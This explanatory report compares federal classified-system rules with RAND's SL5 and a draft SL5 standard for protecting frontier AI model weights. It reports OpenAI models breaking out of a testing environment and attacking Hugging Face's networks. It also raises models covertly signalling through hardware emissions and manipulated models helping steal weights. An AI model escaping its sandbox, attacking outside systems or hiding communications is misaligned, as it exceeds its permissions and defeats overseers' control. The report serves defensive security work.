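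Agencies do not normally publish the plans of action for their classified systems, because a list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker. An outsider can therefore work out which controls a Secret system is supposed to have, but not which are missing or how long an official has agreed to wait for them. A developer would have to negotiate access to that information before lending its weights to an agency.

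## Buildings, staff and encryption for Top Secret information

Much of the protection for a TS/SCI system lies outside its software. The government sets rules for the room that houses the system, the people who may enter that room, and the equipment that encrypts data sent to other sites. RAND's SL5 measures include equivalent protection for any system that holds or can access the weights.

### The room

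ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the directive known as ICD 705, sets the same physical and technical requirements for every SCIF. The details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). RAND pointed developers to the 2021 edition, *ICD/ICS 705 Tech Spec*, which changed only one chapter.

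The requirements for the walls depend partly on whether staff lock Top Secret material in approved safes when they stop work. Staff can't lock a running server cluster in a safe, so a data hall would need approval for open storage or for round-the-clock operation.

| Use of the room | Suggested construction |
|---|---|
| Closed storage, round-the-clock operation, or open storage with outer security | Three layers of plasterboard with sound insulation |
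| Open storage without outer security | The same, plus steel mesh or plywood |
| Vault | Eight inches of reinforced concrete, or quarter-inch steel plates |

Any one of the following is enough for outer security: a guarded compound, a building with controlled entrances, alarmed offices around the SCIF, or a fence with a controlled gate.

A plasterboard wall muffles conversation and slows a burglar, but an armed team could get through it quickly. The government relies on an alarm to bring guards, who have five minutes to reach an open-storage SCIF, or 15 if it has outer security. If an intruder connected a portable drive to a server at ten gigabits per second, copying a 1 TB weight file would take a little over 13 minutes, so guards who took the full 15 would arrive too late. Copying a 250 GB file would take less than four minutes. Under RAND's SL5, a developer avoids this delay by keeping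 several armed guards on site.

People also can't bring phones or other personal electronics into a SCIF unless an official approves an exception. This helps protect against hidden microphones and gadgets such as a $180 USB cable RAND describes, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Officials also inspect SCIFs, and specialists can sweep them for bugs.

An accrediting official from the responsible agency approves the design before construction starts and the finished SCIF before anyone uses it. Accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's guide (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025). The official can accept an alternative to a standard if it gives at least the same protection.

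An agency needs a waiver to exceed a SCIF standard, even when the risk justifies doing so. It might therefore need one to build much stronger walls around a frontier model than around ordinary intelligence files. This makes sense for a system meant to let agencies share each other's SCIFs, but it means the requirements don't automatically rise with the value of the target.

### Signals that leak through the walls

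A computer's radio emissions, sounds and small changes in power use can reveal the data inside it. TEMPEST is the government's name for this problem and for the measures against it. In one demonstration that RAND cited, researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room.

Encryption keys are more at risk than the weights because they are much smaller. A spy who could pick up one bit per second would need about four minutes to get a 256-bit key and about 250,000 years to get a 1 TB file. Someone who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key to read them.

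A specialist called a certified TEMPEST technical authority reviews the plans for each SCIF and recommends countermeasures. A SCIF in the middle of a large controlled site may need little shielding, because a spy can't get close enough to pick up the signals.

Where shielding is necessary, the new requirement is at least 40 decibels for frequencies from 10 kHz to 10 GHz, according to *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a guide by the builder DAVIS Construction. A 40-decibel reduction cuts a signal's power to one ten-thousandth. Because a radio signal's power in open air falls with the square of distance, a spy who could read a signal from 100 metres away without shielding could read it from only about one metre away with it.

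The same shielding helps against malware that has already reached an isolated network. RAND described malware that turned a computer's storage cables into a 6 GHz radio transmitter, and other malware that used a computer's memory to send a Wi-Fi signal. Both signals fall within the shielded frequency range. A third method used the computer's speakers to send ultrasound, which a radio shield wouldn't reliably stop, so RAND's measures include removing the speakers.

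Not every SCIF has the newer protections. According to *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence said in January 2025 that all SCIFs in the United States must meet ICD 705's requirements by the end of 2028. Stolley and colleagues expected many existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild. On May 4, 2026, however, the government stopped requiring formal compliance plans, which many contractors had built around the 2028 date. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield stressed that SCIFs would still have to meet increasingly strict security requirements.

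At a November 2024 meeting of NISPPAC, a committee that advises on security for government contractors, an industry representative complained that there was no government-wide policy for applying ICD 705 and TEMPEST (NISPPAC, 2024). She also doubted that the government could find enough TEMPEST specialists. Two accredited SCIFs may have very different shielding, so a developer that wants protection equivalent to TS/SCI should ask which version of the rules to follow.

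### A data centre that draws 300 megawatts

A SCIF can be as small as a shipping container or as large as an entire building, and costs an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. At those prices, if a lab turned a 500,000-square-foot training site into a SCIF, it would cost $175 million to $500 million. If the site held 200,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $6 billion.

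The openings needed in the walls are a harder problem. Nearly all the electricity the site uses turns into heat. If water carries away 300 megawatts of that heat and warms by 10°C, about seven tonnes must flow through the building every second. Under the specifications, ducts, pipes and conduits count as part of the SCIF's perimeter, and builders are to keep openings in floors and ceilings to a minimum.

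A metal pipe or power cable can also carry signals through a shielded wall. Builders can insert a non-conducting section into a pipe and put filters on power lines. For an air duct, they can use a honeycomb of metal tubes too narrow for radio waves to pass through. To block frequencies up to 10 GHz, each tube would have to be less than 1.5 centimetres wide, so a duct one metre square would need more than 4,400 of them. The honeycomb would restrict the flow of cooling air to the chips.

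Hackers could also get in through the cooling equipment. RAND cites the retailer Target, where attackers reached the network through the heating and cooling system and exposed the financial data of 110 million customers. A lab could keep its pumps, generators and their controls outside the SCIF, with no network connection to the chips. Most repair crews would then never have to enter the SCIF.

Some people would still have to inspect the hardware, because RAND recommends checking every device on an SL5 isolated network about once a week. If the 200,000 chips sat in 25,000 servers and each inspection took ten minutes, the lab would need more than 100 full-time inspectors, or more than 200 if they worked in pairs. Someone would also have to check every replacement part.

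The government also wants American companies to build SCIFs, preferably using US citizens as workers, and may send trained observers to watch them. A lab can't apply these precautions to a site that ordinary contractors have already built. Stolley and colleagues warned that converting a building can cost more than constructing a new one, and that nobody can use a SCIF during the work. A lab could therefore lose the use of its main training cluster for months.

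Even a well-built SCIF does little to stop someone from tampering with chips before delivery, but its shielding and isolation could make it harder for tampered chips to send anything out.

### Investigating and monitoring staff

Someone who works with TS/SCI needs a Top Secret clearance and separate admission to each compartment. Before granting the clearance, the government investigates the person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and drug use. Continuous vetting then runs automated checks of criminal, financial and other records that can reveal a new arrest or debt. Some agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, also use polygraphs.

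Compartments limit what any one spy can reach. Anyone with free access to a room that stores compartmented material must be admitted to every compartment in it. Other visitors may enter only after staff have locked the material away and stopped discussing it. A lab could similarly put the weights in one compartment and the design of its defences in another.

The national insider threat policy covers people who already have access. It requires agencies that handle classified information to combine warning signs from personnel, security and computer records, and to monitor activity on classified networks. At SL4, RAND recommends a programme at least as good for everyone who can use a developer's internal network. Developers can't rely on colleagues to notice a thief. RAND cited a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that people had noticed worrying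 behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases, so in most cases apparently nobody had.

These measures address bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, all of which RAND rated 5 for an OC5 operation. An investigation may uncover hidden debts, relatives whom a foreign state could threaten, or a false work history. But a state can train an agent years before it chooses a target, and that agent may have a clean record.

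Recruiters can also lie about whom they work for. RAND suggested that a spy could approach an employee who wants AI progress to slow down and propose a scheme that seems to help. The employee might have no debts or foreign contacts and no idea that a foreign state was involved. Cleared government employees have leaked secrets despite these checks.

Vetting also produces files that are valuable to spies. Hackers based in China broke into the government's personnel office and got access to tens of millions of records from security clearance application forms. A lab that collected the same details about its researchers would have to protect that information well, because a foreign state could use it to work out whom to bribe or threaten.

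A two-person rule helps when vetting fails, but it works much better against one spy than against two. Suppose 50 people have access to the weights and a foreign state controls two of them. If the lab pairs everyone at random each day, those two have a 1-in-49 chance of being paired on any given day and a 64% chance of being paired at least once in 50 days. RAND's SL3 rules add some protection by also requiring a senior executive's approval for an authorized copy of the full weights.

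### What a private employer can't copy

A private lab can't grant its staff clearances. It can recreate some of the safeguards, but it can't recreate others because of legal limits and because it lacks access to government records.

| Government measure | Can a private lab copy it? |
|---|---|
| Background investigation | Partly; it can check references, court records and credit reports, but not intelligence files |
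| Continuous vetting | Partly; it can buy alerts about some new arrests and debts |
| Rejecting people because of citizenship or national origin | Generally not, unless a government security requirement applies |
| Polygraph screening | Generally not |
| Compartments | Yes |
| Two-person rule | Yes |
| Monitoring of work computers | Largely, within privacy and employment law |
| Criminal penalties for revealing classified information | No; it has to rely on other laws, such as those on trade secrets |

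The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants or staff. There are some exceptions. For example, an employer may test an employee it has reason to suspect of a specific theft, and the federal government may test employees of some intelligence and defence contractors. A lab may not lose much by not using polygraphs. RAND recommended occasional integrity tests at SL4 because some kinds deter misconduct, but it said it was unclear how well they predict who will misbehave.

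The limits on rejecting people with foreign ties are probably more important. A clearance investigator can treat close relatives in a hostile country as a risk, because that country could threaten them. A private employer that turned away everyone with such relatives could face a discrimination claim and might lose many of its best researchers. It could instead give those employees more protection, or work that doesn't involve access to the weights.

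A lab could get around some of these limits by doing classified work under a government contract, but clearances for that work wouldn't automatically extend to everyone who handles its commercial models.

### Encrypting data between sites

When Top Secret data leaves a SCIF over a cable, it has to be encrypted so that anyone who taps the line can't read it. Agencies have two main ways to do this. The traditional one is to use a Type 1 device, which is encryption equipment that the NSA has certified for classified information. The NSA oversees the design of these devices and controls who can have them.

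The other is Commercial Solutions for Classified, an NSA programme that lets agencies combine two layers of commercial encryption. Commercial products that protect national security systems must also go through two validation processes, one run by NIST under FIPS and one run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (Stern, 2026).

The NSA requires two layers because a single commercial product might be flawed or badly set up. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of being able to break any given product. If two products are fully independent, it has a 1% chance of being able to break both. But if half of each product's risk comes from shared code, that chance rises to more than 5%. Agencies therefore need products from different suppliers, or at least products with separate encryption code.

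Separate suppliers also help against deliberate sabotage. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, and used it to read dozens of countries' secrets for decades. A customer that had added a second layer of encryption from an unrelated supplier would have been much harder to spy on.

A private lab normally can't get a Type 1 device without a government sponsor. It can buy many of the commercial products and layer them the same way, but it won't have the NSA's approval for the result.

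Either option makes a wiretap much less useful, but a leading state has other ways to get the weights. RAND estimated that an OC5 operation against an ordinary company would have a 40–60% chance of exploiting a weakness in encryption or authentication, and a more than 80% chance of bribing or persuading an employee. Unless the lab uses confidential computing, an attacker inside the server could also read the weights while the chips are using them, without breaking either layer.

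### Moving to post-quantum encryption

A powerful enough quantum computer could break the methods that most systems use to agree on secret keys and to sign software. Post-quantum algorithms are replacements designed to resist such an attack. The NSA has chosen a set of them, called CNSA 2.0, for national security systems, and the Committee on National Security Systems added a timetable in 2025.

The deadlines below for national security systems come from Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The deadlines for other federal systems come from a June 2026 executive order, reported in Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026).

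| Systems | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National security systems | All new purchases | January 1, 2027 |
| High-impact systems and high-value assets | Agreeing on keys | December 31, 2030 |
| High-impact systems and high-value assets | Digital signatures | December 31, 2031 |
| National security systems | Everything | 2035 |

The government office that tests borrowed models could fall under both timetables. Its unclassified copy of the weights is on a high-impact system, so the 2030 and 2031 deadlines apply. Its Secret copy is on a national security system. The White House budget office's migration plan, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), excludes such systems. The NSA's director oversees their security as National Manager, a role set out in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

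On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). It also advised them to build systems that can switch algorithms easily, in case someone finds a weakness in a new one. *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings* (Faisal, 2026) reported that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. The NSA didn't name the companies or the affected systems.

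In a separate joint statement, officials said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Otto reported, however, that researchers expect attacks to improve. Experts interviewed in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

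Spies can record encrypted data now and decrypt it years later, which is one reason to hurry. This risk is probably less serious for weights than for many government secrets. A state that recorded a transfer of weights in 2026 and decrypted it in 2035 would get a nine-year-old model. It might still contain dangerous knowledge, but it would be worth much less than a new one.

Forged signatures could be a greater danger to a lab, because an attacker who forged a supplier's signature could make a malicious update look genuine and use it to steal the lab's latest model. The federal timetable puts keys before signatures, which suits agencies whose secrets stay sensitive for decades. A lab might reasonably upgrade the signatures on its most important software as early as its keys.

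Two layers of encryption may not solve the problem, because both could use the same algorithm to agree on keys. A lab moving weights between two of its own sites could instead have two employees carry a random 256-bit key from one site to the other, so that the sites never have to agree on a key over the network. The lab would then have to trust the couriers and protect the key at both ends.

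## What the draft SL5 standard adds to classified requirements

The SL5 Task Force, led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, is trying to turn RAND's description of SL5 into a standard. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a group of about 40 people who wanted US AI labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology, the US nonprofit that hosts the task force, describes a group of about 50 people in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip suppliers and data centre operators.

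The task force wants a lab to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the slow work is already done. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, vetting staff and adding security features to chips. The target date is 2028 or 2029.

### How the draft builds on existing rules

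The draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue. It covers 43 controls in ten families (groups of related controls) and adds guidance for AI developers. About half of the 43 are already in NIST's high baseline, and the main difference for those is how strict the requirements are. For example, the high baseline requires an agency to monitor and control its system's connections to outside networks. The task force kept that control and banned the connections altogether.

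Meeting all 43 controls would not bring a lab to SL5. The task force plans to build the complete standard on IL6, the Defense Department's level for Secret cloud services, and has promised a mapping between the two. As of December 2026, neither the mapping nor a version of the standard later than 0.1 appears to be public.

An unsigned prototype, *SL5 Control Catalog*, gives some idea of the method. It builds IL6 from FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, the overlay for classified information and the Defense Department's additions, in that order. Later sources override earlier ones where they conflict. It then changes some selections for SL5 and adds new controls. Users can choose extra assumptions, such as treating AI as an insider threat or distrusting construction firms.

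### A network with no outside connections

Under the draft, a lab keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. All of the network's equipment sits in rooms that meet ICD 705, the government's standard for SCIFs. The network can span several sites.

Within this network, the lab sets up one or more Weight Enclaves. These are smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and the few systems that have to read them, such as those that train the model or study its inner workings. Other systems can send requests to an enclave and receive answers, but can't read the weights. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility.

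Taken literally, the ban on outside connections would prevent a lab from offering such a model to the public over the internet. RAND, by contrast, allowed customer-facing models at SL5 if the lab kept them in a new kind of hardware module.

IL6 requires part of this. It keeps a service off the internet but connects it to the shared Secret network. Top Secret networks are also separate from the internet, but agencies can share them. ICD 705 governs the rooms that hold the data, so it doesn't stop an agency from copying a file from one approved room to another.

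The lab still has to bring in data from outside, such as text for training. The draft requires a physically separate staging area, where software checks the data before anyone moves it inside. People then review what the software flags, or a sample of it. The checks look for ordinary malware and also for text or images meant to manipulate a model, because a manipulated model might help an attacker steal weights. Classified networks have long screened incoming files for malware, but those rules were not designed for content that manipulates models. The task force admits that nobody can yet reliably detect such content from a sophisticated attacker.

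### A physical limit on outgoing data

Hardware restricts how much data can leave each enclave, so even a thief who has escaped notice can't take the weights quickly. The draft leaves the exact limit to each lab, which chooses one that would make theft take too long to be worthwhile, given the size of its model.

RAND's SL4 example would allow 50 GB a year for a 1 TB model. At about four bytes per token, that is 12.5 billion tokens of text, enough to give 1,000 researchers 50,000 tokens each per day for 250 working days. That is probably plenty for people who read the answers themselves.

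It would not be nearly enough for automated research. If 10,000 AI agents each produced 50 tokens a second and sent everything out of the enclave, they would use up the year's allowance in about seven hours. The task force suggests several ways to send less:

- running the systems that need the most data inside the enclave
- removing the model's reasoning and sending out only its answers
- combining many results into a summary
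- sending out a plan for an experiment and letting a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out

If reasoning made up 90% of what the agents wrote, removing it would extend the allowance from seven hours to about three days. The lab would have to combine several of these methods or accept a looser limit.

The public rules for the federal tiers don't require a limit like this. IL6 inherits FedRAMP High's control on preventing exfiltration. It is also the only level that bans certain uses of network storage on outside systems, according to myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, an unofficial list of Defense Department controls. These controls restrict where data can go but not how much data can leave.

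### Training across several sites

The draft does not allow a lab to connect two enclaves directly over a network. To move more data between them than the limit allows, the lab must have someone carry it on encrypted drives.

This could be a serious problem for a lab that trains one model at several sites. The sites have to keep exchanging updates, and in ordinary training an update can be about as large as the model. Under the 50 GB limit, one site would need 20 years to send a single 1 TB update. If couriers could swap drives once a day, a 100-day training run would allow 100 exchanges, but ordinary training may need many thousands.

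The lab could put all its training in one building, if it could get enough power there. It could also let each site train separately for a day at a time and then combine the results, if that produced a good enough model. The task force lists distributed training as a key open question. Couriers create a new risk because each trip takes a copy of the weights outside the secure rooms, so the lab would have to keep the decryption key away from the drives.

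Federal rules are looser here. Two Secret or Top Secret sites can exchange data over a fast link if they use approved encryption.

### Encryption between sites

The wider network may connect sites if each connection passes through at least two encryptors from different suppliers. Federal rules for classified data only partly require this, because an agency can use a single Type 1 device instead of two commercial layers.

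The draft is stricter about cables than the SCIF rules. Enclave traffic that leaves the secure rooms has to travel through hardened or alarmed conduit even if the lab has encrypted it, whereas the SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. A lab could do this fairly easily between two buildings on one campus, but it would need hundreds of miles of protected conduit to connect two cities.

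The task force chose FIPS 140-3 Level 3, the second-highest level, as the minimum for encryptors, but it hasn't decided whether that is enough against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. It considers Type 1 equipment better and suggests that labs may prefer it if the government cooperates.

The answer probably matters less for the weights than it seems. Enclaves send out only a limited amount of data, so a spy who broke both encryptors couldn't collect a full copy of the weights from the cable in a reasonable time. But the spy could read the lab's research code or send false commands to a computer at the other end.

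The encrypted drives are a better target because each could hold a large part of the weights. The Level 3 requirement covers only the encryptors between sites, and the draft leaves other encryption choices to existing frameworks and the lab's own policies. A lab that can get only limited help from the NSA should perhaps ask for help with the drives first.

### Chips that keep out their own host

AI chips work alongside a general-purpose computer, called the host, which sends them programs and data. The draft requires a form of confidential computing that protects the chips' memory even from an attacker who has taken over the host, in these steps:

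1. Encrypted data arrives at the chip.
2. The chip blocks the host from the part of its memory that it is about to use.
3. The chip decrypts the data and does the calculation.
4. The chip encrypts the result.
5. The chip lets the host back into that memory to collect the encrypted result.

The chips also encrypt the data they send each other, resist physical tampering, and run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Each chip can prove to another computer which firmware it is running, so a lab can check the firmware before sending the chip any weights.

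The rules for classified systems cover only a small part of this. The CNSS baselines require computers to check their own software at startup if they support it, but a Secret or Top Secret site could meet that requirement and still let the host read everything on its AI chips.

Chip companies have to add these features before they finish a chip's design, so a lab that wants them by 2028 has to persuade those companies well in advance. The task force isn't sure that suitable chips will be available in time.

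A state could also tamper with the chips during manufacture and bypass all of these protections. The draft tells labs to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling is a good way to check whether a feature works as the manufacturer promised, because a design flaw affects every chip, but it is much less useful against sabotage of a few chips. If a state had tampered with 20 out of 200,000, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, including X-rays and electrical tests.

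Labs must shield the room and also put the computers that handle weights in shielded racks. One reason is that a model might learn to send messages by varying the radio signals that its own hardware gives off. The racks must reduce signals by 100 decibels, compared with 40 for new shielding in SCIFs. A spy who could read an unshielded signal from 100 metres away would have to get within about a millimetre of a rack. The task force is still considering whether a weaker specification would be enough.

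### Only signed code

Inside an enclave, the chips run only code that the lab has tested and signed. This includes the small operations that make up a larger calculation, because an attacker might combine several harmless operations into one that leaks the weights. The lab must also prevent such combinations, for example by having the chips accept operations only in an approved order.

Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, which would slow debugging. Suppose a researcher needs 20 attempts to fix a bug. At a minute per attempt, she would normally finish in 20 minutes. If testing and signing each version took two hours, she would need 40 hours. The draft reduces this problem by letting researchers run unreviewed code on the wider network, away from the weights, where they could fix most bugs using a less sensitive model.

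NIST's high baseline and the tiers that build on it require part of this by allowing federal agencies to run only software on an approved list. But the list could include a programming tool that lets a researcher run any code she types, so the restriction might do little to protect the weights.

### Five tiers of staff vetting

The draft gives every job at the lab one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for the people who look after the weights. The requirements increase with each tier:

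| Tier | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Close monitoring of work with the weights, restrictions after leaving the job |

The lab repeats the screening every 18 months for SenL-1 and every 13 months for SenL-5. Only people at SenL-5 can enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be at SenL-5.

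Most of the draft's measures are stricter than the rules for IL6 and TS/SCI, but its vetting is weaker because a private lab can't search the government's intelligence files. The task force concedes that labs may need the government's help, through classified contracts, an agreement to share information or a new law.

The two-person rule can make up for some of this weakness, but it also works better when vetting is good. Suppose a lab has 20 people at SenL-5, and each has a 2% chance of secretly working for a foreign state. The chance that at least two do is about 6%. If better vetting cut each person's chance to 1%, that figure would fall to less than 2%.

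In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access, to be developed by two federal agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and DCSA, which oversees contractors that hold classified information. Nevo thought this might require exceptions to employment law and cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as an example. Even with that process, labs would have to decide how to vet foreign citizens and staff in other countries. The task force also doubts that labs can monitor staff as closely as it wants in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

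### The draft compared with each federal tier

In this table, "in part" means the tier requires a weaker version of the measure or lets the agency or company decide how far to apply it. A question mark means public documents do not establish whether the tier requires the measure, usually because an overlay or an agency's own rules might.

| Measure | FISMA high | Class D | IL6 | TS/SCI | Draft SL5 |
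|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside network connections | No | No | In part | In part | Yes |
| Weights in an isolated enclave in one building | In part | In part | In part | ? | Yes |
| Physical limit on outgoing data | No | No | No | ? | Yes |
| Two-person approval for work on weights | No | No | ? | ? | Yes |
| Two different encryptors between sites | No | No | In part | In part | Yes |
| AI chips that keep out their host | No | No | No | ? | Yes |
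| Only signed code near the weights | In part | In part | In part | In part | Yes |
| Shielding against leaked signals | No | No | Depends on the site | Depends on the site | Yes |
| Staff vetting | Agency decides how deep | Company decides how deep | Government clearance | Top Secret clearance and compartments | Private vetting |

The four entries under TS/SCI are question marks because each intelligence agency tailors its own controls and does not publish the result. An agency that guards an especially valuable file may well have added two-person approval or a limit on outgoing data, but a lab can't assume a system has these controls just because it is authorized for TS/SCI.

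The limit on outgoing data is probably the most important requirement for a lab that can't yet meet the whole standard. It works even when an attacker has got past the other defences, and a lab can add it without waiting for new chips or government help.

### What self-certification is worth

Under the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager, instead of a government official, would certify that its rooms meet the SCIF standard. The task force itself asks whether this provides meaningful assurance.

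Experience in other industries suggests that companies' assessments of their own security are often unreliable. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares how US regulators and industry bodies enforce security rules. For years, the government relied mainly on health care companies to assess their own protection of patient data. When it began to audit a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors assess themselves, until audits in 2019 found that some had not even set up multifactor authentication. Those findings led to the outside assessments in CMMC.

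These companies had failed at fairly simple tasks. Certifying a room against a foreign intelligence service is harder, and a security officer doing it at an AI lab would be under great pressure to approve. Suppose a site holds $6 billion worth of chips that last five years. Each idle day costs about $3.3 million, so if the officer found a gap in the shielding that took three weeks to fix, the delay would cost nearly $70 million. A government official could insist on the repair without worrying about the cost to her employer.

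Self-certification is more credible for some requirements than for others. Anyone with the right instruments can measure how well a wall blocks radio signals, and the lab could hire an outside company to repeat the test. A lab would have a much harder time showing that nobody hid a device in the wall during construction, or that its choice of site took account of what foreign spies were doing nearby. The government uses trained observers to monitor construction and intelligence reports to assess sites.

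A lab could therefore get real protection by building to ICD 705, but a customer or government would have little reason to treat the lab's own certificate as equivalent to accreditation.

### Who might certify a lab

Mitch and colleagues outlined three ways to check AI developers' security, which they offered as illustrations and not as finished plans:

| Proposal | Who would certify | Who would take part | RAND level it aims for |
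|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Every developer of high-risk models | Roughly SL3 to SL4 |
| Authorization for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Developers that want federal customers | Up to SL5 |
| Industry certification | A consortium of AI companies | Volunteers | Whatever the members agree on |

**Mandatory standards** would require Congress to pass a law. The institute could then inspect labs, arrange for government hackers to test them, and order a lab to stop training a model. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million. Mitch and colleagues thought this approach would provide the most security. As an example of a requirement, they suggest that labs must stop sophisticated states from stealing weights. Yet the measures they had in mind correspond to SL3 and SL4, so a lab could meet the standard without being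 ready for a leading state's top-priority operations.

The strictest rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model using fewer operations than that, and the model would be just as attractive to thieves.

The proposal on authorization for federal use is the only one that explicitly includes SL5. Developers would need SL5 before agencies could use their models with Secret or Top Secret data. The rules would also cover how developers protect models during development, which current FedRAMP certificates can leave out.

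FedRAMP would need new staff and powers to handle classified data. A lab could also avoid the requirement by turning down classified work. If SL5 were very expensive, some labs probably would, and their weights might be just as dangerous if stolen.

Under industry certification, independent auditors would check each member of a consortium of AI companies, and the consortium would publish the results. AI companies know their own systems well and could update the rules quickly. But a company that disliked the rules could leave, so the members might settle for weak ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends private auditing, partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do the whole job.

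Beyond certification, Nevo proposes that the White House lead a national effort lasting a few years, and that the government eventually build and own SL5 data centres, which private partners would help to run. The Energy Department's national laboratories work in a similar way. Nevo did not say who would certify these sites. If the Defense or Energy Department owned one, its own officials would presumably authorize it, as they do the department's other systems.

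Nevo also wanted the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command to attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and insiders' passwords. This would test whether a system meets the definition of SL5 much more directly than a list of controls does. A few successful defences would still not prove much. If each attack had a 50% chance of success, a lab would have about a 6% chance of surviving four in a row.

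### Objections on cost and speed

Critics of strict security rules usually say they favour large companies and slow everyone down. Mitch and colleagues reported that many small firms already find the rules for classified and defence work too expensive, and that some avoid such work as a result. They also warned that strict American rules could help competitors in countries such as China. Without strict rules, though, a company has too little reason to pay for protection, because it suffers only part of the damage when someone steals its model. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't.

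Nevo proposed that the government develop the tools first and decide later whether to require them, to avoid slowing anyone down. Nevo expected the full-scale data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. Under this plan, labs could also put off using the tools until after a theft.

Accreditation could also take too long. The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months, but accrediting a SCIF typically takes 12 to 18. A lab would therefore need accreditation before deciding to switch, and the government would have to inspect the building before it held any secrets.

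Testers may also be in short supply. CISA once spent eight months on a simulated attack against a single federal agency, according to Mitch and colleagues. If five labs each needed four tests of that length a year, the government would need at least 14 teams. Shorter tests would need fewer people, but a lab would learn less from them about an attacker who can spend years on one target.

Nevo suggested starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Inspectors could practise there, and the government could move a model into one at short notice if, after training, the model proved unexpectedly dangerous. A pilot site would not need a training site's huge power supply and cooling, so the government could probably finish it much sooner.

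## Where frontier model weights are kept and under which accreditation

A developer usually keeps copies of a model's weights in several places. It trains the model on one cluster, serves customers from others, and may put copies in government clouds disconnected from the rest. The rules differ by location, and some copies come under no government rules.

| Where the copy is | Federal accreditation in late 2026 |
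|---|---|
| Developer's training cluster and research machines | None required |
| Servers for ordinary customers | None required; some services have FedRAMP Moderate (now Class C) |
| Government cloud regions | FedRAMP High (now Class D), sometimes with IL5 |
| Secret clouds | IL6 |
| Top Secret clouds | Authorization under Intelligence Community Directive 503 |
| A government tester's own system | FISMA or national security rules, depending on the system |

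One developer's weights can be spread across several systems, as with Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, customers can reach Claude through the company's own API, Amazon's ordinary cloud, Amazon's GovCloud region for government work, Google's Vertex AI, and Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions. Some of these services may share machines, but an isolated classified region needs its own copy of the weights.

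### The developer's own computers

A model's weights first exist on the training cluster, and they may exist only there until training ends. A developer that trains models for its own business doesn't need a federal official's permission to run the cluster.

Developers also get private certificates. Anthropic offers customers documents from SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two commercial schemes for checking a company's security practices. It also has an outside assessor's letter on NIST SP 800-171 for Claude Enterprise, its product for businesses, but notes that the letter is not a government authorization. Because the letter is about Claude Enterprise, it does not establish that the training cluster has the same safeguards. Even if it did, SP 800-171 is only one of RAND's 41 items for SL3.

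Thiergart said in May 2025 that labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though they would probably do so less in future. A 1 TB file fits on a laptop's drive, and limiting a data centre's outgoing traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the laptop out of the building.

Thiergart also estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 on RAND's scale and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal estimate based on contact with the companies, which do not publish their levels, and it is now 18 months old. If the estimate was right, most labs could not then have relied on their defences to stop a professional criminal group, let alone a leading state.

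A developer's FedRAMP certificate can leave out its internal systems, including the ones where it tests new models. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) describes how OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said he did not want companies with that approach to security in the federal marketplace.

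### Servers for ordinary customers

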